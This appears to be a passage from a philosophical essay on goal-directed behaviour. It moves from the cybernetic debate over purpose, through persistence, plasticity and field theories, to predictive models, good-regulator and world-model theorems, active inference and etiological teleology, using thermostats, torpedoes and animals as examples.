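Richard Taylor, a philosopher at Brown University, thought the definitions were far too broad. *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness* (Taylor, 1950) points out that a perfectly still object would have "behavior" if other things were moving around it. It also objects that the word "correlation" is never defined. Ordinarily, two things are correlated if they stand in some mutual relation, and almost anything that stops does so in some relation to something else. A firework supplies its own energy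 and ends up in a definite place, such as a lawn, but nobody thinks it was trying to get there. Taylor suspected that we can identify the goal of a lifeless process only by tacitly bringing in human purposes.

In *Purposeful and Non-Purposeful Behavior*, Rosenblueth and Wiener reply to Richard Taylor, who they say seemed to object to almost everything in the 1943 paper. They describe a car that follows a man along a road with the clear purpose of running him down, and ask what important difference it would make to our analysis of the car's behaviour if mechanical sense organs and controls steered it instead of a driver.

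It makes very little difference to the man on the road. If he jumps behind a tree and the car swerves after him, he should keep dodging. But the description of the case already gives the car's purpose, and Taylor wanted to know how to find it. The swerve suggests a better answer, which is to require that the object reach the same outcome despite disturbances. The car corrects its course when the man jumps aside, whereas the firework doesn't turn back to the lawn if the wind blows it towards the road.

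Nahas reports that Rosenblueth and Wiener also widened their classification to include passive purposeful behaviour, such as that of a compass needle or a weighted roulette wheel. In 1943 they had given roulette as an example of a device designed for purposelessness. If gluing a weight to the wheel is enough to give it a purpose, then having a purpose in their sense is no evidence that a thing has a mind.

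In a rejoinder, Taylor granted that the reply had removed some difficulties, and explained purpose by belief and desire. He used "belief" broadly enough that a man whose chair collapses counts as having believed it would hold him, even if he never thought about the chair. He added that an agent doesn't have to watch his own behaviour to know his purpose. This is true of people, and a description of inputs and outputs doesn't explain it. But it concerns how people know their purposes, and an amoeba could have a purpose without knowing it.

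Taylor also noticed that Ralph Barton Perry, a Harvard philosopher, had discussed nearly the same thesis in 1917, using the thermostat as an example. In *Purpose as Tendency and Adaptation*, Perry provisionally defined a purposive action as one determined by its agreement with the agent's expectation. This definition is closer to James's view and excludes the thermostat, unless a thermostat can have expectations.

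### Persistence and plasticity

Three later writers tried to define the difference between the car and the firework more exactly. Lee and McShea (2020) summarise their views in *Operationalizing Goal Directedness*. Gerd Sommerhoff proposed in 1950 that a goal-directed system has to modify its behaviour in relation to its target. Richard Braithwaite proposed in 1953 that it moves towards its goal under a variety of circumstances. Ernest Nagel, Blanshard's critic, added in 1979 that the system's parts have to respond to changes in one another so as to correct deviations.

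Biologists now use two terms that come from this work. *Persistence* is returning to a course towards the goal after a disturbance, and *plasticity* is finding such a course from different starting points. A homing torpedo is persistent if the noise of passing whales draws it aside and it turns back towards its target ship once they have gone. It is plastic if it finds the ship when launched from either the south or the west.

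We can put both into one definition. Let *D* be a stated range of disturbances, including different starting points. Let *R* be the responses the system can make, and *G* the set of outcomes that count as reaching the goal. Write *f*(*d*, *r*) for the outcome when disturbance *d* meets response *r*. The system is directed to *G* over the range *D* if:

1. For every *d* in *D*, there is some *r* in *R* for which *f*(*d*, *r*) is in *G*.
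2. For every *d* in *D*, the system makes a response of this kind.
3. No single *r* would do for every *d* in *D*.

The third condition excludes a brick in a wall, which stays in place in all weathers without changing what it does.

Suppose a thermostat controls a boiler, and the goal is to keep a house between 19 and 21 °C. Running the boiler constantly keeps the house 30 degrees warmer than the air outside, and running it half the time keeps it 15 degrees warmer. The boiler therefore has to run half the time when it is 5 °C outside and constantly when it is −10 °C. The thermostat can keep the house within the target range when the outside temperature is between −11 and 21 °C, though no fixed running time would work across all those temperatures. At −20 °C, the house can't get above 10 °C even if the boiler runs constantly. So the thermostat is directed to this goal over outside temperatures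 from −11 to 21 °C, but not over a wider range.

For a homing missile, the disturbances are crosswinds and the target's turns, the responses are fin settings, and the goal is to pass close enough to destroy the target. The missile meets the definition for all the turns it can match. Tighter turns are outside the range of disturbances it can correct for.

Lee and McShea prefer to measure persistence and plasticity by degree. They measure persistence by how much more likely a thing is to move towards the goal than it would be by chance, and plasticity by how much longer its path gets as it starts further away, compared with the path of something that heads straight there. They applied the measures to bacteria swimming up a chemical gradient and to a person following a heat gradient, and concluded that the two are partly independent. The measures don't show which things have goals, because a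 researcher has to choose the goal before measuring anything.

### The ball and the pendulum

A ball released anywhere inside a bowl eventually settles at the bottom. The disturbances are pushes too weak to send it over the rim. The response is the force along the slope, which pushes the ball back towards the bottom from whichever side it is on. The ball therefore meets all three conditions. So does a pendulum that friction brings to rest, though without friction it would swing for ever.

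Nagel excluded the ball because it has no internal mechanism whose parts respond to one another. The biologist Ernst Mayr similarly distinguished processes that follow an internal program from those that follow only natural laws. Interacting parts can't be enough, though, because a ball and the two springs holding it affect one another, and the ball returns to the middle just as mindlessly.

It seems better to ask whether we could break the link between disturbance and response while leaving both in place. If someone cuts the thermostat's wire, the house can still get cold and the boiler can still burn, but the cold no longer starts the boiler. If they swap the connections instead, cold turns the boiler off. The ball in the bowl has no separate connection to cut or swap, because its position on the slope fixes which way the slope pushes it.

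This separates goal-directed behaviour from other behaviour roughly where most people would, but it requires looking inside the object, which the 1943 method ruled out. It also helps little as a criterion of mind, since the thermostat still qualifies.

### Goals that do not exist

"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" (1943) states that goal-directed behaviour requires signals from the goal at some point. Lee and McShea report that the philosopher Israel Scheffler objected in 1959 that people can search for things that don't exist, such as the Holy Grail or the philosopher's stone, which can't send signals to correct them.

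But the paper's own definition of error suggests an answer. A thermostat set to 20 °C in a house at 15 °C compares the present temperature with the setting on its dial. It gets no signal from a house at 20 °C, because there isn't one. William Powers, an American control theorist, built a psychology on this point in the 1970s. In his view, a control system controls its own input by comparing it with a standard it already contains. The man looking for the Grail may likewise compare each cup he finds with a description he remembers, and go on looking when it doesn't match.

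A thermostat's setting can specify an outcome without predicting it. If the windows are open and the house stays at 15 °C, the thermostat has failed, but nothing in it is mistaken, because the setting is more like an instruction than a forecast. The setting is a present state that picks out an end without foresight. Neither James's theory nor Blanshard's quite allows for this, because James's involves an idea of the end, while Blanshard's elm shoot grows without anything in it that represents a tree.

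The reply still leaves much of the search unexplained. The man needs some idea of where the Grail might be, and he can't work out which castle to visit from a stored description of a cup.

### One behaviour, several goals

A torpedo that homes on propeller noise reaches the source of the noise, reaches the ship and destroys itself. If its course is persistent and plastic with respect to one of these outcomes, it is usually persistent and plastic with respect to all three, so we can't tell from the definition which one is the goal.

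An experimenter can often distinguish between possible goals. If she tows a loudspeaker playing propeller noise well behind the ship and the torpedo follows the loudspeaker, she has evidence that its goal was the noise rather than the ship. She can get this evidence without asking what the navy wanted, which partly answers Taylor.

Further tricks, however, will make the goal appear to lie inside the torpedo. An experimenter who interferes with its microphones may find that it steers to keep two electrical signals equal, wherever the noise is. We could trick the walker hurrying down the hill to catch a bus in a similar way. She will run towards a convincing picture of a bus, but we wouldn't conclude that she only wanted to see something that looked like one. When she finds that she can't get on, she will be annoyed and look for a real bus. Unlike the torpedo, she has other ways to check whether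 she has succeeded. The test therefore gives more believable results for creatures that can discover their mistakes. For simple machines, several descriptions of the goal may fit equally well.

### Failing every time

The definition requires success throughout the range, but a thing can have a goal and never reach it. If it is −30 °C outside all winter, the boiler will run constantly and the house will never get above freezing. The thermostat is still directed towards 20 °C in the sense that it would keep the house there in milder weather. Lee and McShea's measure of persistence also allows for failure, since it counts movement towards the goal whether or not the thing reaches it.

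Neither answer works for every case. Douglas Ehring objected in 1984 that Nagel's account can't handle impossible goals, because it requires a system to be capable of achieving its goal. Someone trying to square the circle wouldn't succeed under any circumstances, and it isn't clear which of his attempts take him closer. Squaring the circle seems to be his goal because he has a test for a successful construction and keeps rejecting constructions that fail it. That requires something in him that represents the end, as the search for the Grail did.

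A torpedo with its steering wired backwards poses a different problem, because it turns away from every ship and would do so in any weather. People will still say it is meant to hit ships, but they are relying on how it came to exist, not on anything it does or would do. The philosopher Larry Wright's theory, which explains goals by past consequences, suits this case better.

### Guidance by a surrounding field

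Biologists have revived persistence and plasticity as marks of goal-directed behaviour in the last fifteen years, chiefly through the work of Daniel McShea. Babcock and McShea (2023), in *Goal Directedness and the Field Concept*, explain both by a *field*, a large physical structure that surrounds a thing and directs it from wherever it happens to be. A sea turtle finds the beach where it hatched by following the earth's magnetic field, which still guides the turtle if a current carries it off course. They say that nothing has to come from the future, because the field extends through space and can guide the thing everywhere along the way.

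One example is the dung beetle, which rolls its ball away from the dung pile before other beetles can steal it. Researchers fitted some beetles with shields that blocked their view of the night sky. These beetles became disoriented, while those that could see the Milky Way kept to straight lines. The experiment shows that the beetle relies on the sky to keep a straight course, so a description of its nerves and muscles alone would be incomplete.

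An animal seems to use the field to detect where it is or which way it is facing, and something in the animal determines where it goes. Two turtles from different beaches may pass through the same patch of sea and turn towards different coasts. The magnetic field there is the same for both, so the difference has to come from the turtles. Similarly, nothing in the Milky Way favours a dung beetle leaving the dung pile. These cases don't support Babcock and McShea's claim that "only the field" directs.

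The theory also counts many kinds of things as fields. A swarm of mosquitoes is a field because caribou move towards places with fewer mosquitoes. Even wants and intentions are fields. But if the walker's intention to reach the foot of the hill is a field, the theory is no longer an alternative to the view that her idea of the end guides her, because it has only renamed that idea.

Babcock and McShea accept that the ball in the bowl is goal-directed, but only minimally, because it is so simple. The Aeon essay *A new field theory reveals the hidden forces that guide us* says the theory even explains falling rocks, so the stone that rolled down the hill may also count as goal-directed.

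García-Valdecasas (2025), in *Living systems are targeted*, objects that this view counts too many physical processes as teleological. He distinguishes *terminal* processes, which run towards greater entropy (roughly, disorder), from *targeted* ones, which exploit that tendency to keep something away from equilibrium. A cup of tea cools to room temperature, and cools again if you reheat it. Its cooling is persistent and plastic, but terminal. A human body in the same room is targeted, because it uses up food to stay at about 37 °C. He adds that living things produce their own sources of guidance and are targeted towards themselves as well as external fields.

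His distinction explains better than degrees of complexity do why the tea and the ball seem different from animals. The thermostat is a harder case, since it also keeps a house away from equilibrium by burning fuel, but he can reply that it maintains the house and not itself. Nahas makes a related criticism of the older theory, arguing that the machines cyberneticians built to model purpose left out the purpose of an organism's self-regulation, which is to keep the organism alive. Nahas also thinks a goal has to belong to some agent. Barandiaran and Rama, in *Sensorimotor teleology and goal-directedness*, also base goals on self-maintenance, and they include how an organism maintains its patterns of sensing and moving. Accounts like these have to explain why a person can aim at something that does nothing to maintain her, such as giving her life for someone else.

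In *Agency as internal control*, the field theorists Babcock and McShea (2024) hold that an agent needs both a goal and the right kind of internal organisation, which gives it some control of its own. They can therefore say that the rock has a goal without calling it an agent, let alone saying that it has a mind.

### Levin's cells and James's formula

Babcock and McShea took their idea of a field partly from Michael Levin, a developmental biologist at Tufts University. In one experiment they describe, researchers cut the head and tail off a flatworm and altered the electrical state of the remaining piece, which then grew a head at each end. When the researchers cut off both heads, it grew two again, and it kept doing so although nobody had changed its genes.

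The experiment is good evidence that something besides genes helps determine which shape the tissue restores. It is weaker evidence of anything like intelligence, because a simple physical system can behave in a similar way. If a ball sits in one of two hollows in a bowl, a hard push will send it over the ridge between them, and it will then return to the second hollow after smaller pushes.

Levin relies on James for a stronger claim. He credits James with the idea that intelligence is the ability to reach the same end by different means, and applies it to cells and tissues. His group's tadpole experiments fit this idea better than the flatworm example does. The researchers disturbed early development so that parts of the face began in the wrong places. As the animals grew, these parts moved along unusual paths, and many of the faces became largely normal.

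This supports the outward half of James's criterion, because the paths varied but the outcome stayed much the same. It gives no reason to think a tissue has an idea of a face. Cells might respond to signals from their neighbours and stop moving when the signals reach a certain level, as a boiler shuts off when the house is warm.

James's example of the frog in a jar also shows a limit of error correction. A torpedo that always turns towards the noise of a ship will run into a sandbank between them, because every route around the sandbank starts with a turn away from the noise. To swim straight to the rim of its jar, James's frog would have needed some way to register that it could reach the air by first moving away from it.

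## What a predictive model adds to control

Thermostats and homing torpedoes work without predicting what will happen next. A heating system is a simple enough example to show the benefits and drawbacks of prediction in numbers.

### A controller with and without a warning

Let *x*(*t*) be the error at step *t*, the number of degrees by which a room is above or below its target. Let *d*(*t*) be the disturbance during that step, and *u*(*t*) the heat the controller adds, both in degrees. Then:

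*x*(*t* + 1) = *x*(*t*) + *d*(*t*) + *u*(*t*)

A feedback controller sets *u*(*t*) = −*x*(*t*), so it adds as many degrees as the room is below target. Suppose the room starts on target, and at step 0 a gust through the front door takes away 4 degrees. The controller measures no error yet, so it adds nothing, and *x*(1) = 0 − 4 + 0 = −4. It then adds 4 degrees, and *x*(2) = −4 + 0 + 4 = 0, so the room is cold for one step. A more accurate thermometer wouldn't help, because the controller responds only to errors that already exist.

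An engineer adds a sensor to the door handle. Whenever the handle turns, the controller adds 4 degrees at once, on top of its usual correction. If a gust follows, *x*(1) = 0 − 4 + 4 = 0, and the room never gets cold. But if somebody turns the handle of a locked door, there is no gust, and *x*(1) = 0 + 0 + 4 = 4.

| | Error at step 0 | Step 1 | Step 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Feedback only, gust | 0 | −4 | 0 |
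| Feedback and cue, gust | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Feedback only, handle turns but no gust | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Feedback and cue, handle turns but no gust | 0 | 4 | 0 |

A feedback controller can be wrong only about the present, for example if its thermometer sticks. A controller that uses a signal from the door handle to predict heat loss can be wrong about the future. If the door turns out to be locked, the signal represented a loss of heat that never happens.

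The sensor's value depends on how often gusts follow. If the probability is *q*, a full response leaves an error of 4 degrees with probability 1 − *q*, while ignoring the handle leaves the same error with probability *q*. So the full response is better when *q* is above one half. If large errors are much worse than small ones, a partial response is better still. Adding 4*a* degrees gives an average squared error of 16[*q*(1 − *a*)² + (1 − *q*)*a*²], which is smallest when *a* = *q*. With *q* = 0.9, the controller should add 3.6 degrees, which gives an average squared error of 1.44, compared with 1.6 for the full response and 14.4 for feedback alone.

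Animals have both kinds of control. Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, describe a centre in a cow's brain that makes the muscles and liver generate more heat only after the blood has cooled. But if an experimenter drives ice-cold air past the cow, the temperature in its brain rises without falling first, because the skin has already detected the cold. Conant and Ashby regard correction by error as a primitive method that the cow mostly keeps in reserve. It is still useful, because in the room example it also removes the 4 degrees that a false alarm adds.

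The signals from the handle and the cow's skin meet the definition of a prediction, because each stands for a later loss of heat and can turn out wrong. A sceptic could still say that the word is generous for signals that only trigger reflexes. Neither signal gives any information about what would happen if the controller or the cow did something else.

### Prediction without control, and control without prediction

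A computer that forecasts frost makes predictions, which can be wrong, but it does nothing about the frost. The centrifugal governor of a steam engine controls the engine's speed without predicting it. Two balls on hinged arms spin with the engine. When the engine speeds up, they swing outwards and partly close the steam valve, and when it slows down, they drop and open the valve again. The height of the balls arguably stands for the engine's current speed, but nothing in the governor stands for its speed a minute from now.

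Dewey's criterion requires both prediction and control, because the consequence that a thing signifies has to guide what the creature does. A weather forecast guides a gardener who reads it and covers her beans, but it doesn't guide the computer that produces it. The governor's movements suit the circumstances, as the hen's sitting does, but they don't signify any consequence.

Having both prediction and control isn't enough unless the predictions help select the act. If the forecasting computer has a thermostat that cools its chips, it both predicts and controls, but its forecasts have nothing to do with the cooling. In the controller with the door sensor, the prediction does help select the act, though the controller has only one possible response when the handle turns. Dewey's householder could compare the results of several possible acts.

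### Craik's small-scale models

Kenneth Craik, a Cambridge psychologist, proposed a mechanism that could do this. Craik (1943), in *The Nature of Explanation*, starts from the power of thought to predict events, whose value he says Dewey and other pragmatists had noted. He divides the process into three steps, using the example of an engineer designing a bridge:

1. She translates the bridge and the train that will cross it into numbers or other symbols.
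2. She derives further symbols from these by calculation.
3. She translates the result back, by building the bridge or by recognising that what happens is what she predicted.

The engineer learns what she would have learned by building the bridge and sending a train across. Craik notes that machines can make such predictions too. Lord Kelvin's tide predictor used pulleys on levers to combine oscillations of different frequencies, and its output rose and fell like the tide at a given place, though the machine didn't look like a tide. Craik calls something a *model* if it has a similar "relation-structure" to the process it imitates, meaning that it works in the same way in the respects that matter at the time.

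Craik's account avoids a problem with the view that ideas are images. It allows Blanshard's two scientists to have models of the same breakfast, one in pictures and the other in words, just as a map and a timetable can both represent the same railway.

Similarity of structure is very common, however, and is not enough for prediction. Craik notes that a pool empties in much the same way as an electrified cat's fur discharges. For prediction, something has to use one process to find out about the other, and Craik says that inorganic nature lacks the receptors and means of communication for this. *The Mind as a Predictive Modelling Engine*, a thesis that builds on his work, accordingly treats prediction as the core function of mental models.

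Craik hypothesised that the brain works like these machines. An organism that carries a "small-scale model" of its surroundings and of its own possible actions can try out alternatives, choose the best, and react to situations before they arise. A model of the tides, by contrast, does not include the harbour master's actions, so he can use it to predict high water but must work out for himself when to sail.

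The heating system can show what the model of possible actions contributes. Suppose the heater can add or remove at most 2 degrees per step. At step 0 a sensor on the garden gate gives warning that a visitor will open the door at step 1 and let out 4 degrees. The controller uses the equation for *x*(*t* + 1) as its model and calculates what would follow from each plan:

| Plan | Heat added at steps 0, 1, 2 | Errors at steps 1, 2, 3 | Sum of squared errors |
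| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wait for the gust | 0, 2, 2 | 0, −2, 0 | 4 |
| Heat fully in advance | 2, 2, 0 | 2, 0, 0 | 4 |
| Heat a little in advance | 1, 2, 1 | 1, −1, 0 | 2 |

The last plan is best if large errors matter more than small ones. It first makes a comfortable room too warm, which a feedback controller would never do. It also adds 2 degrees at step 1, when the room is still too warm. James's frog, which has to swim down to reach the air, faces the same kind of problem.

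Craik's theory doesn't require the model to be conscious, but he denied that he was treating thought as an inactive accompaniment to mechanical processes in the brain. He hoped to learn what consciousness does by finding where purely mechanical explanations fail. This is a reasonable strategy, but such explanations don't seem to fail for the kind of planning in the table.

### Rosen's anticipatory systems

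Robert Rosen, an American theoretical biologist, used models of this kind to answer the old puzzle about time. In *Anticipatory Systems*, first published in 1985, Rosen (2012) notes that a system is strictly anticipatory if its present change depends on future circumstances. Scientists exclude such systems because they would violate causality, but living things often behave as if they were strictly anticipatory. Rosen thought predictive models could explain this. He defined an anticipatory system as one that contains a predictive model of itself, its environment or both, and changes its present state according to the model's predictions about a later time.

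A strictly anticipatory system would follow a rule like *x*(*t* + 1) = *F*(*x*(*t*), *x*(*t* + *h*)), in which its state *h* steps ahead helps determine its next state. Rosen replaces that future state with *x̂*(*t* + *h*), the state the model predicts. The prediction exists at time *t*, so every cause still comes before its effect. *Robert Rosen's anticipatory systems*, an introduction to the theory, also states that anticipatory systems don't violate causality.

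This is a version of the reply that a present idea of the end explains the act, except that a mechanism can replace the idea. It also accounts for failures, as when the heater comes on although the door is locked. In a preface to the second edition, Rosen's daughter Judith makes the stronger claim that the future is as powerful a cause of what living things do as the past. The locked door counts against this claim, because the heater should have stayed off if the future itself were the cause.

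Rosen thought that much biological behaviour depends on models, even at the level of molecules. One of his examples is forward activation, in which a substance early in a chain of chemical reactions speeds up an enzyme further along, so that the enzyme is ready before its own raw material arrives. The early substance does the same job as the signal from the door handle. It can mislead, but the cell does not need to work out what would happen under other conditions. Rosen deliberately leaves aside how a system gets its model and how good the model is, so his definition includes both this enzyme and an engineer designing a bridge, while Dewey's account applies much more easily to the engineer.

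### Does every good regulator need a model?

Craik offered his theory as a hypothesis. Roger Conant, an engineer, and W. Ross Ashby, a British pioneer of cybernetics, believed they could prove something similar. They concluded that a brain must learn by forming models of its environment if it is to regulate successfully and efficiently for survival. People usually remember their theorem by the paper's title, "Every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system", which claims more than they proved.

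Suppose the weather is either cold or mild. The controller can run a gas boiler, run an electric heater or do nothing. On a cold day, either device brings the room to 20 °C and doing nothing leaves it at 5. On a mild day, either device brings it to 35 and doing nothing leaves it at 20. Conant and Ashby measure success by the *entropy* of the outcomes, a number that is larger the more the outcomes vary and zero if the outcome is always the same. The proof then runs:

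1. Suppose a controller with the lowest possible entropy sometimes heated the room on cold days and sometimes did nothing. There would be two outcomes on such days, 20 °C and 5 °C.
2. If it chose the commoner of these outcomes slightly more often, the outcomes would vary less and the entropy would fall.
3. But the entropy was already as low as possible, so the best controller never mixes responses that have different outcomes in the same weather.
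4. It might still toss a coin on cold days between the boiler and the electric heater, because both give 20 °C. If it always used the boiler instead, the outcomes would be just as good.
5. So there is a best controller that always gives the same response to the same weather.

This controller's responses are a mathematical function of the system's states. Conant and Ashby call that a model because the controller's behaviour mirrors the system's.

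The controller that tosses a coin is an exception to the slogan. It regulates as well as any other, but its responses aren't a function of the weather. Conant and Ashby acknowledge such controllers but say they are unnecessarily complex. Low entropy means constancy, which need not be good. By their measure, a house that stays at 5 °C all year is perfectly regulated.

A more serious weakness is that a function from states to responses can be very simple. It may be a two-line rule that turns the boiler on in cold weather and off in mild weather, or even a constant response if one response suits every state. A controller that follows the two-line rule can't predict what would happen if the boiler broke. The theorem therefore gives no support to the idea that regulation needs foresight, since the best controller in the example doesn't need to predict anything.

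Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, prove a theorem that covers every good regulator, but they change what it means to have a model. They call an agent a good regulator if some set of joint states of agent and environment contains only acceptable states, and the two never leave that set once they are in it. They show that an observer can treat each internal state of such an agent as a belief about the environment, and that these beliefs change as evidence requires.

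A thermostat with two internal states, "on" and "off", illustrates this. The acceptable temperatures are 19, 20 and 21 °C. The room warms by a degree each step while the thermostat is on and cools by a degree while it is off. The thermostat switches off at 21, switches on at 19, and stays as it was at 20. If it starts on at 19, then after each reading it is either on at 19 or 20, or off at 20 or 21. An observer can therefore interpret "on" as the belief that the room is at 19 or 20, and "off" as the belief that it is at 20 or 21. If the thermostat is on and its sensor then registers 21, an agent with the "on" belief should conclude that the room is at 21. The thermostat switches to "off", whose matching belief is only that the room is at 20 or 21. Virgo and colleagues allow an agent to forget, so its new belief can be vaguer than the evidence.

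The mathematics also applies to a doorstop, which has only one state, so an observer can attribute to it a single belief that never changes. Virgo and colleagues accept this and call the model trivial. They contrast the doorstop with a detective, whose internal states change as she eliminates suspects, so the beliefs an observer attributes to her would match what she knows about the case. They add that the observer imposes the beliefs and goals, but the patterns that make an interpretation possible are real.

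The claim is now that a controller can be interpreted as having a model, not that it must have one. This makes the theorem more general, although it covers only deterministic systems that change in discrete steps. It also explains why a simple device can control something without any visible model. But a criterion of mind has to distinguish the detective from the doorstop, and Virgo and colleagues say that this needs more work.

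### What an agent with many goals has to know

The roboticist Rodney Brooks argued in 1991 that intelligent behaviour needs no internal model, because the world is its own best model. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, reach the opposite conclusion about agents that, unlike a thermostat, can achieve many different goals. They define a *world model* as an approximation of the probability that each action leads from one state to another. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that the term may also refer to video generators or learned simulators.

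The theorem rests on these assumptions:

- The environment has a finite number of states, any state can be reached from any other, and the probabilities never change. There are at least two possible actions.
- The agent observes the state of the environment completely, and never chooses at random.
- It can pursue sequences of up to *n* subgoals, and alternatives between such sequences. For each of these goals, its chance of success is at least 1 − *δ* times the best possible chance.

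Richens and colleagues show how to recover the probabilities from the agent's choices. Suppose a push opens a stiff door with probability 0.8. An experimenter gives a robot a choice between two goals. If it beeps first, it succeeds if the door opens at most *k* times in its next hundred pushes. If it flashes a light first, it succeeds if the door opens more than *k* times. A competent robot will flash when *k* is 60 and beep when *k* is 95. It will switch when *k* is about 80, so the experimenter can estimate the probability at about 0.8 just by watching which signal the robot gives as she varies *k*. She can repeat this for every action and state.

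If *P* is the true probability, the error of the estimate is at most the square root of 2*P*(1 − *P*)/((*n* − 1)(1 − *δ*)). For the stiff door, with *δ* = 0.1, the maximum error is about 0.30 if the robot can handle sequences of 5 subgoals, and about 0.06 if it can handle 101. An experimenter can therefore recover a more accurate model from an agent that can handle longer sequences.

Richens and colleagues prove, however, that nobody can recover even rough probabilities from the choices of a perfect agent that pursues only immediate results. Such an agent may need to know which of two levers is more likely to work, but it doesn't need to know how likely either is.

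They also trained agents in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. All the agents failed completely at some goals, so the guarantee didn't apply to them. But the average error of the recovered model still fell as the agents became able to handle longer sequences, at about the predicted rate. This suggests that the result doesn't depend on competence at every goal, though the environment was tiny.

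Richens and colleagues' theorem is stronger than Conant and Ashby's because it concerns what would follow from actions. They object that a "model" in the older theorem could assign the same action to every state. But they acknowledge showing only that the agent's choices encode a world model, not that the agent uses one to plan. An enormous table listing the right action for every goal and history would satisfy their theorem without any planning. No animal could store such a table, so this is a weak objection to the claim that a versatile animal has a predictive model, but it shows that the claim depends on facts about storage and learning as well as on the theorem.

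*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) drops two of the theorem's assumptions, extending it to agents that act partly at random and to environments they can't fully observe. The result holds even if all states look the same to the agent. Cifuentes explains that, for the goals in the proof, the best strategy is to judge which alternative is more likely and then move at random until it happens. The agent can even achieve a goal without knowing it. Cifuentes adds that the result might not hold if there were a penalty for taking too long. When the agent can't tell states apart, having a world model amounts to knowing some probabilities, which is very different from trying out a bridge as Craik's engineer does.

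James kept Romeo's goal fixed and varied the obstacles, while Richens and colleagues vary the goal. Their test is more revealing. A mechanism can be good at getting round one sort of obstacle to one sort of goal without any general information about what its actions do, but it's much harder to see how it could pursue thousands of new goals without that information.

### Active inference and planning depth

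An agent with a world model still needs a way to choose its actions. *Active inference*, a theory that the neuroscientist Karl Friston and others developed, uses the same mathematics to describe perception and choice. The agent's model assigns a probability *p* to each possible observation, and the *surprise* of an observation is −log *p*, which is large when *p* is small. Surprise is usually too hard to calculate, so the agent reduces *free energy*, which is never lower than the surprise. It can do this by changing its beliefs to fit what it senses, or by acting so that what it senses fits the model. If the model gives a high probability to a room temperature of 20 °C, a cold room is surprising, and turning on the heater reduces the surprise.

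This seems to confuse wanting with expecting. A passenger on a sinking ship expects to get wet but wants to stay dry. Versions of the theory that include planning address this by separating the outcomes the agent prefers from those it predicts. For each possible sequence of actions, the agent estimates how far the results would be from what it prefers and how uncertain it would remain about the state of the world. It favours sequences that keep both low. Dewey's hiker reduces both by probing the river before she crosses.

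*Planning depth* is the number of steps these sequences cover. With a depth of one, the controller that has warning of a visitor will do nothing at step 0, because the room is comfortable and extra heat would make it too warm at step 1. With a depth of two, it will add one degree. The number of sequences grows exponentially with depth. With three actions to choose from, there are 9 sequences of two steps and 59,049 of ten, so a creature that can plan ten steps ahead needs some way of ignoring most of them.

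Critics object that the mathematics of free-energy accounts fits far too many things. López-Díaz and Gershenson (2026), in *A Matter of Time*, point out that pendulums, candles and power grids may all have the kind of statistical description these accounts rely on. One can assign a high probability to a pendulum's resting position and say that the pendulum moves towards less surprising states, but this adds nothing to the physics.

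The objection rules out the general formula as a test for agency or mind. It is weaker against the claim that a particular animal plans a certain number of steps ahead, because a pendulum doesn't compare sequences of movements. But the mathematics can't show that the animal compares them either. As long as nothing else changes, a controller with a fixed rule to add one degree whenever the gate opens behaves exactly like one that works out that it should add one degree. To tell them apart, an experimenter could halve the heater's power and give both controllers that information. Only the planning controller could then change its plan before making a mistake.

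### Goal-directedness without agency

López-Díaz and Gershenson, who work on complex systems at Binghamton University, propose that anticipation is what separates agency from goal-directedness. They distinguish four conditions:

- *Autonomy*: the organism rebuilds the structures that keep it going, such as membranes and enzymes, from materials it takes in.
- *Goal-directedness*: its activity tends to maintain what it needs to survive.
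- *Agency*: it changes its dealings with its surroundings in the light of possible futures, and its capacity to do so comes from its own organisation.
- *Open-endedness*: it can remake the variables and standards that determine what will count as surviving in future.

They don't regard these as stages evolution must pass through, and they allow for exceptions. On these definitions, a cow that warms itself only after its blood has cooled is showing goal-directed behaviour, which begins to look like agency if the cow warms itself as soon as the cold air reaches its skin. The heating system with the door sensor also acts in advance, but it isn't an agent in their sense, because an engineer supplied both its target and its sensor, and it does nothing to rebuild itself.

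This account keeps what was right in the cybernetic idea that purpose can exist without foresight, and it gives anticipation a definite further role. Its requirement that the capacity come from the organism itself also answers the complaint about pendulums and candles. But it makes agency depend on both anticipation and self-maintenance, and a system could have one without the other. A robot might plan a long journey in detail, using a model it had learned itself, while relying on people for its repairs. It would anticipate far better than the cow, and it isn't obvious why needing a mechanic should count against its being an agent.

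López-Díaz and Gershenson follow earlier work in holding that anticipation is implicit in an organisation that produces all its own working parts. This creates a tension in the theory, because if they are right, every complete organism will anticipate to some extent, and it will be hard to find one that is goal-directed without being an agent. They can reply that simpler chemical systems, which lack some of the relations found in a complete organism, might maintain themselves without anticipating anything.

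One possible test of the theory is to give an animal a cue without the event that usually follows it. If the animal prepares anyway, something in it has anticipated wrongly. But the animal may be preparing only because doing so after this cue has helped it in the past, and it may not know what its action would bring about.

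## Acting on past consequences and acting on foreseen ones

A broody hen will sit on china eggs for weeks. Sitting normally keeps eggs warm until they hatch, and hens do it because their ancestors that sat left more chicks than hens that wandered off. The behaviour suits an event three weeks in the future, but its explanation lies entirely in the past. It is unclear whether a bird with no idea of a chick can sit in order to hatch her eggs, though it is natural to describe her that way.

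The American philosopher Larry Wright gave a definition in the 1970s on which it can. Charles Taylor (not the Richard Taylor who criticised Rosenblueth and Wiener) had proposed something similar in 1964. Koons (1998), in *Teleology as Higher-Order Causation*, states their shared view as two conditions. An act *B* is for the sake of *G* if:

1. *B* tends to bring about *G*.
2. *B* occurs because it tends to bring about *G*.

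The stone on the hill meets only the first condition. Rolling tends to take it to the bottom, but it doesn't roll because of this tendency. The woman walks down because walking down tends to get her to the bottom. Her walk also tends to wear out her boots, but she isn't walking because of that, so the definition separates her end from the other results of her walk.

An act's tendency to produce an outcome exists before the outcome does, so nothing has to act backwards in time. In *Function and Teleology*, Garson describes two ways this tendency can help cause the act. Either the agent represents the outcome in advance, as the walker does, or earlier acts of the same kind had that outcome, which led to more such acts, as with the hen.

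The philosopher Ruth Millikan wanted the definition to refer to the past, so that a behaviour *B* occurs because *earlier instances* of *B* tended to bring about the goal *G*. Wright refused. Millikan then asked how a truth about the present case could cause anything in the present. Koons answers that the tendency is a timeless fact about what leads to what, rather than a fact about the present case, and that such facts can explain events.

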